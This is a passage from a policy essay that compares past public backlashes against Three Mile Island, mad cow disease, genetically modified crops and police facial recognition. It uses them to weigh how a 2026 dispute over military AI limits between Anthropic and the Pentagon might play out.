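Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...*, attribute most of the decline to economics. Until the early 1970s, demand for electricity grew by about 7% a year, a rate that doubles it in ten years. After the oil shocks, it grew by about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23. Utilities had ordered plants for the faster growth, and by 1975 they had 35% more capacity than they needed at peak demand, compared with the usual 15% to 20%. Interest rates then reached about 20% around 1980, which made it very expensive to borrow for plants that take a decade to build.

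Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner, made a similar argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in January 1980. Congress's auditors at the GAO also began their account with the oil embargo and falling demand forecasts, although they thought the accident had hardened public opposition and led to closer scrutiny of the industry.

Koomey and Hultman accept that the safety rules introduced after the accident raised costs and delayed some plants already under construction, and that the industry lost credibility. Nobody can say whether utilities would have started ordering again in the 1980s without the accident. But France, Germany and Britain also had rising costs and delays without a comparable accident, so the American industry would probably have struggled anyway. Looking only at 1979 and the lack of orders in the 1980s would greatly overstate the effect of public anger. Researchers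 studying the Anthropic dispute could make the same mistake if they attribute to public anger trends that began before February 2026.

### Stricter rules nationally, bans in the states

The federal government responded to Three Mile Island with regulation. The NRC required better equipment, operator retraining and regular emergency drills, and it stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. The industry set up its own body to police safety. The presidential commission didn't call for a halt to licensing, and *Kemeny's Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*, a critical column on consumer advocate Ralph Nader's website, describes the industry's relief. Utilities kept finishing the reactors they had started, and the number in operation rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990.

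Some states banned new plants, but the earliest bans came before the accident. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *What is a Nuclear Power Plant Construction Moratorium?* (2026) dates Rhode Island's restrictions to 1974 and California's to 1976, and counts twelve later states. California prohibited new reactors until the federal government had a permanent solution for nuclear waste. That condition helped the law survive in court. Only the federal government may regulate radiation safety, but the Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1983 because California had justified it on economic grounds.

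The country still has no permanent store for the waste, so a law written as a temporary measure has lasted fifty years. Downs expected this of measures that governments adopt while the public is alarmed. States began to repeal their bans when they wanted more electricity. Wisconsin repealed its ban in 2016, and others followed as data centres increased demand and governments tried to replace fossil fuels (Kaufman, *States are lifting bans on nuclear power*). In April 2026 New Jersey became the sixth state to repeal its moratorium fully (Kaufman, *New Jersey becomes second state this year to lift its nuclear moratorium*). California's legislature has only commissioned a study on partly lifting its ban (Penn, 2026, *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*).

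### Mad cows and modified soybeans

British vets identified BSE, or mad cow disease, in 1986, and for ten years ministers told the public that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a burger in front of television cameras. On 20 March 1996, the health secretary told Parliament that exposure to BSE was the most likely cause of a new and fatal brain disease in ten young people. An official inquiry concluded in 2000 that the government hadn't lied, because it had believed the risk to humans was remote, but that its campaign of reassurance had been a mistake.

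Monsanto's genetically modified soybeans reached European ports a few months after the BSE announcement. The beans were unrelated to BSE, but officials were again telling the public that something new in the food supply was safe. American exporters had also mixed the modified beans with ordinary ones, so shoppers couldn't avoid them. Two British supermarket chains had introduced a clearly labelled, lower-priced purée made from modified tomatoes in February 1996, and it sold well for a couple of years. That suggests many people objected less to the technology than to having no choice about it.

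BSE can't be the whole explanation. Austria didn't find a case in its cattle until 2001, yet more than 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition against genetic engineering in 1997. Environmental groups such as Greenpeace were already well organised in Europe. The crops also offered shoppers little, since farmers and seed companies got most of the benefit. The scandal probably made officials' answers less convincing to people who already had other reasons to object.

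European law required approval before anyone could sell a genetically modified crop, and approvals stopped in 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new ones until the European Union had rules on labelling and tracing. They held 30 of the 87 votes in the EU's Council, where 26 were enough to prevent the majority needed for approval. The European Commission had some power to approve products when governments were deadlocked, but didn't use that power again until May 2004, when it allowed imports of a modified sweetcorn.

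By then the EU had adopted the rules in two regulations from 2003. Companies must label food if more than 0.9% of an ingredient comes from a modified crop, even if the food is an oil so refined that no laboratory could find the altered DNA. They must also keep records that trace the crop through the supply chain. Each approval expires after ten years unless the EU renews it. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused undue delay but didn't decide whether the crops were safe.

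The rules make a large exception for meat, milk and eggs, which need no label if the animals ate modified feed. European farmers import huge quantities of modified soy for feed and couldn't easily replace it, whereas supermarkets could easily find another oil for their biscuits. The exception resembles those that armed forces obtained in treaties on weapons they still wanted.

In the United States the same soybeans met little resistance. The Food and Drug Administration had decided in 1992 to treat most modified foods like any others, and by 2000 farmers were planting modified varieties on more than half of the country's soybean land. That year campaigners found StarLink, a modified maize that regulators had approved only for animals, in taco shells. Companies recalled about 300 products, and the manufacturer stopped selling the seed. Regulators stopped approving crops only for animals, but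 they didn't halt approvals altogether.

StarLink suggests that a broken assurance is not enough to produce a strict law. The American campaigners had a clear violation and a famous brand to complain about. But they had no equivalent of the five governments that could stop approvals, and the crops were already in most American kitchens.

### Facial recognition and the companies that paused

The case against facial recognition began with evidence of errors. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for classifying faces as male or female, including products from IBM and Microsoft. It misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) soon tested the separate task of identifying suspects. It ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition, which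 wrongly matched 28 of them with police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used a lower confidence setting than the company recommended for police work.

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition. More than a dozen other cities followed, and Portland, Oregon, also banned private businesses from using it in public places. San Francisco's police weren't using the technology when the ban passed, so they gave up very little.

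In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all restricted their sales within four days.

| Company | Promise in June 2020 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | To stop offering general-purpose facial recognition | In 2023 it won a British government contract for a biometrics system that included matching faces |
| Amazon | To stop police use of Rekognition's face matching for one year | It extended the pause indefinitely in 2021; a 2024 list showed the FBI starting a Rekognition project, described as a search for items such as weapons in images |
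| Microsoft | Not to sell facial recognition to US police until a federal law governed it | It repeated the restriction in its terms for an AI service in 2024 |

The pauses held up better than skeptics might have expected, though IBM's contract shows how much depends on the meaning of a phrase like "general-purpose". They did less to restrain the police, who could buy facial recognition from specialists such as Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photographs from the internet without asking the people in them. Amazon said it hoped its one-year pause would give Congress time to write rules. Members of Congress introduced a bill that same month to halt federal use of the technology, but it never passed. Under the pre-emption model, pressure for legislation would ease somewhat once the famous companies had withdrawn, but Congress has failed to pass so many technology bills that the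 pauses may have made no difference.

Some of the bans didn't last, and police got around others. Virginia stopped most local police from using facial recognition in 2021 and replaced the ban with a set of conditions a year later. New Orleans banned it in December 2020, then allowed it in violent crime investigations in 2022 after the murder rate rose. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin got around their cities' bans by asking neighbouring forces, which the bans didn't cover, to run searches for them.

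### The European ban and its military exemption

The EU went further with its AI Act, which since February 2025 has banned several kinds of AI systems, whoever makes them. These include systems that score people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment, systems that guess employees' emotions, and systems that build databases of faces by indiscriminately copying photographs from the internet, as Clearview did. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

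The Act also bans the police from using live facial recognition to identify people in public places, except to look for a missing person or a suspect in certain serious crimes, or to prevent a terrorist attack. Even then, national law must allow it and a court or an independent authority must have approved it. The European Parliament had voted for a ban without these exceptions, but national governments insisted on them.

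None of this applies to AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". An army could buy the kind of face database that the Act forbids the police to use, and an intelligence agency could run live facial recognition in a railway station without asking a judge, unless another law forbade it. If the police then borrowed the system to investigate ordinary crimes, the Act would apply.

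The exemption is based on the EU's treaties, which leave national security to member states. The Act's preamble also says that international law is a more suitable framework for military AI. In practice, that leaves the matter to the talks in Geneva, where governments still haven't agreed to negotiate a treaty. The Act would therefore not have imposed either of Anthropic's two limits on a defence ministry.

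### Why the outcomes differed

What the law allowed by default mattered at least as much as the strength of public feeling. A genetically modified crop was illegal in Europe until governments approved it, so a minority of governments could keep it out by refusing. In the Geneva weapons talks, a minority can instead keep a weapon legal. American military AI is also legal by default, so critics who want to restrict it need majorities in both chambers of Congress and usually 60 votes in the Senate. Directive 3000.09 requires approval for autonomous weapons, but that approval comes from within the Pentagon. Senator Gillibrand's bill would move some of those decisions to Congress, which could matter more than any change to the definition of human judgment.

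The availability of substitutes helps explain how long the restrictions lasted. States gave up little by banning new reactors when utilities had more power plants than they needed, and they repealed the bans when electricity became scarce. New Orleans reversed its policy on facial recognition when crime rose. Support for restricting military AI could also weaken in a war, particularly support for restricting drones that have to work without a radio link. Domestic surveillance is different because investigators who can't search everyone's data can still get a warrant for one person's.

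Organised opponents were active in all of these disputes, including the ones they lost, so their presence does little to predict the outcome. It helped when they had fewer people to persuade. San Francisco's ban needed the votes of only a few city supervisors, while the federal bill had to pass Congress. Cities can't impose a similar ban on the Pentagon.

People also reacted differently depending on who had reassured them. When a regulator loses credibility, people can demand a better one. After BSE, the EU set up a separate food safety authority to assess risks, and after Three Mile Island the NRC had to reform itself as well as the industry. A company that loses credibility, such as IBM or Amazon, can satisfy many critics by withdrawing a product. In 2026 the companies had made the promises, but the Pentagon wanted them dropped, so a company can't end the dispute by changing its mind.

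### When the government is the customer

The NRC didn't buy the reactors it licensed, and European governments didn't need modified soybeans themselves, so both could regulate without losing a tool they relied on. The Pentagon, by contrast, writes the rules on autonomous weapons, buys the software and decides what the public may know about it. Parliament could ask a health secretary about ten patients, but nobody outside the government can inspect a classified network to see what a model did before a strike.

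Ordinary buyers also had more power in the earlier cases. European supermarkets dropped genetically modified ingredients because shoppers might refuse to buy the food, and each refusal removed some of the demand for the crop. When a person deletes ChatGPT, the company loses a customer, but the Pentagon's demand for AI doesn't fall and the company can keep its military contract.

Facial recognition is the closest of these precedents because the police, like the military, are part of the state. City councils banned it, which shows that elected officials will sometimes restrict their own agencies. But a council controls its police department's budget, can hold public hearings and faces no foreign rival. Congress has similar powers over the Pentagon, including control of its budget, and used them against Total Information Awareness in 2003.
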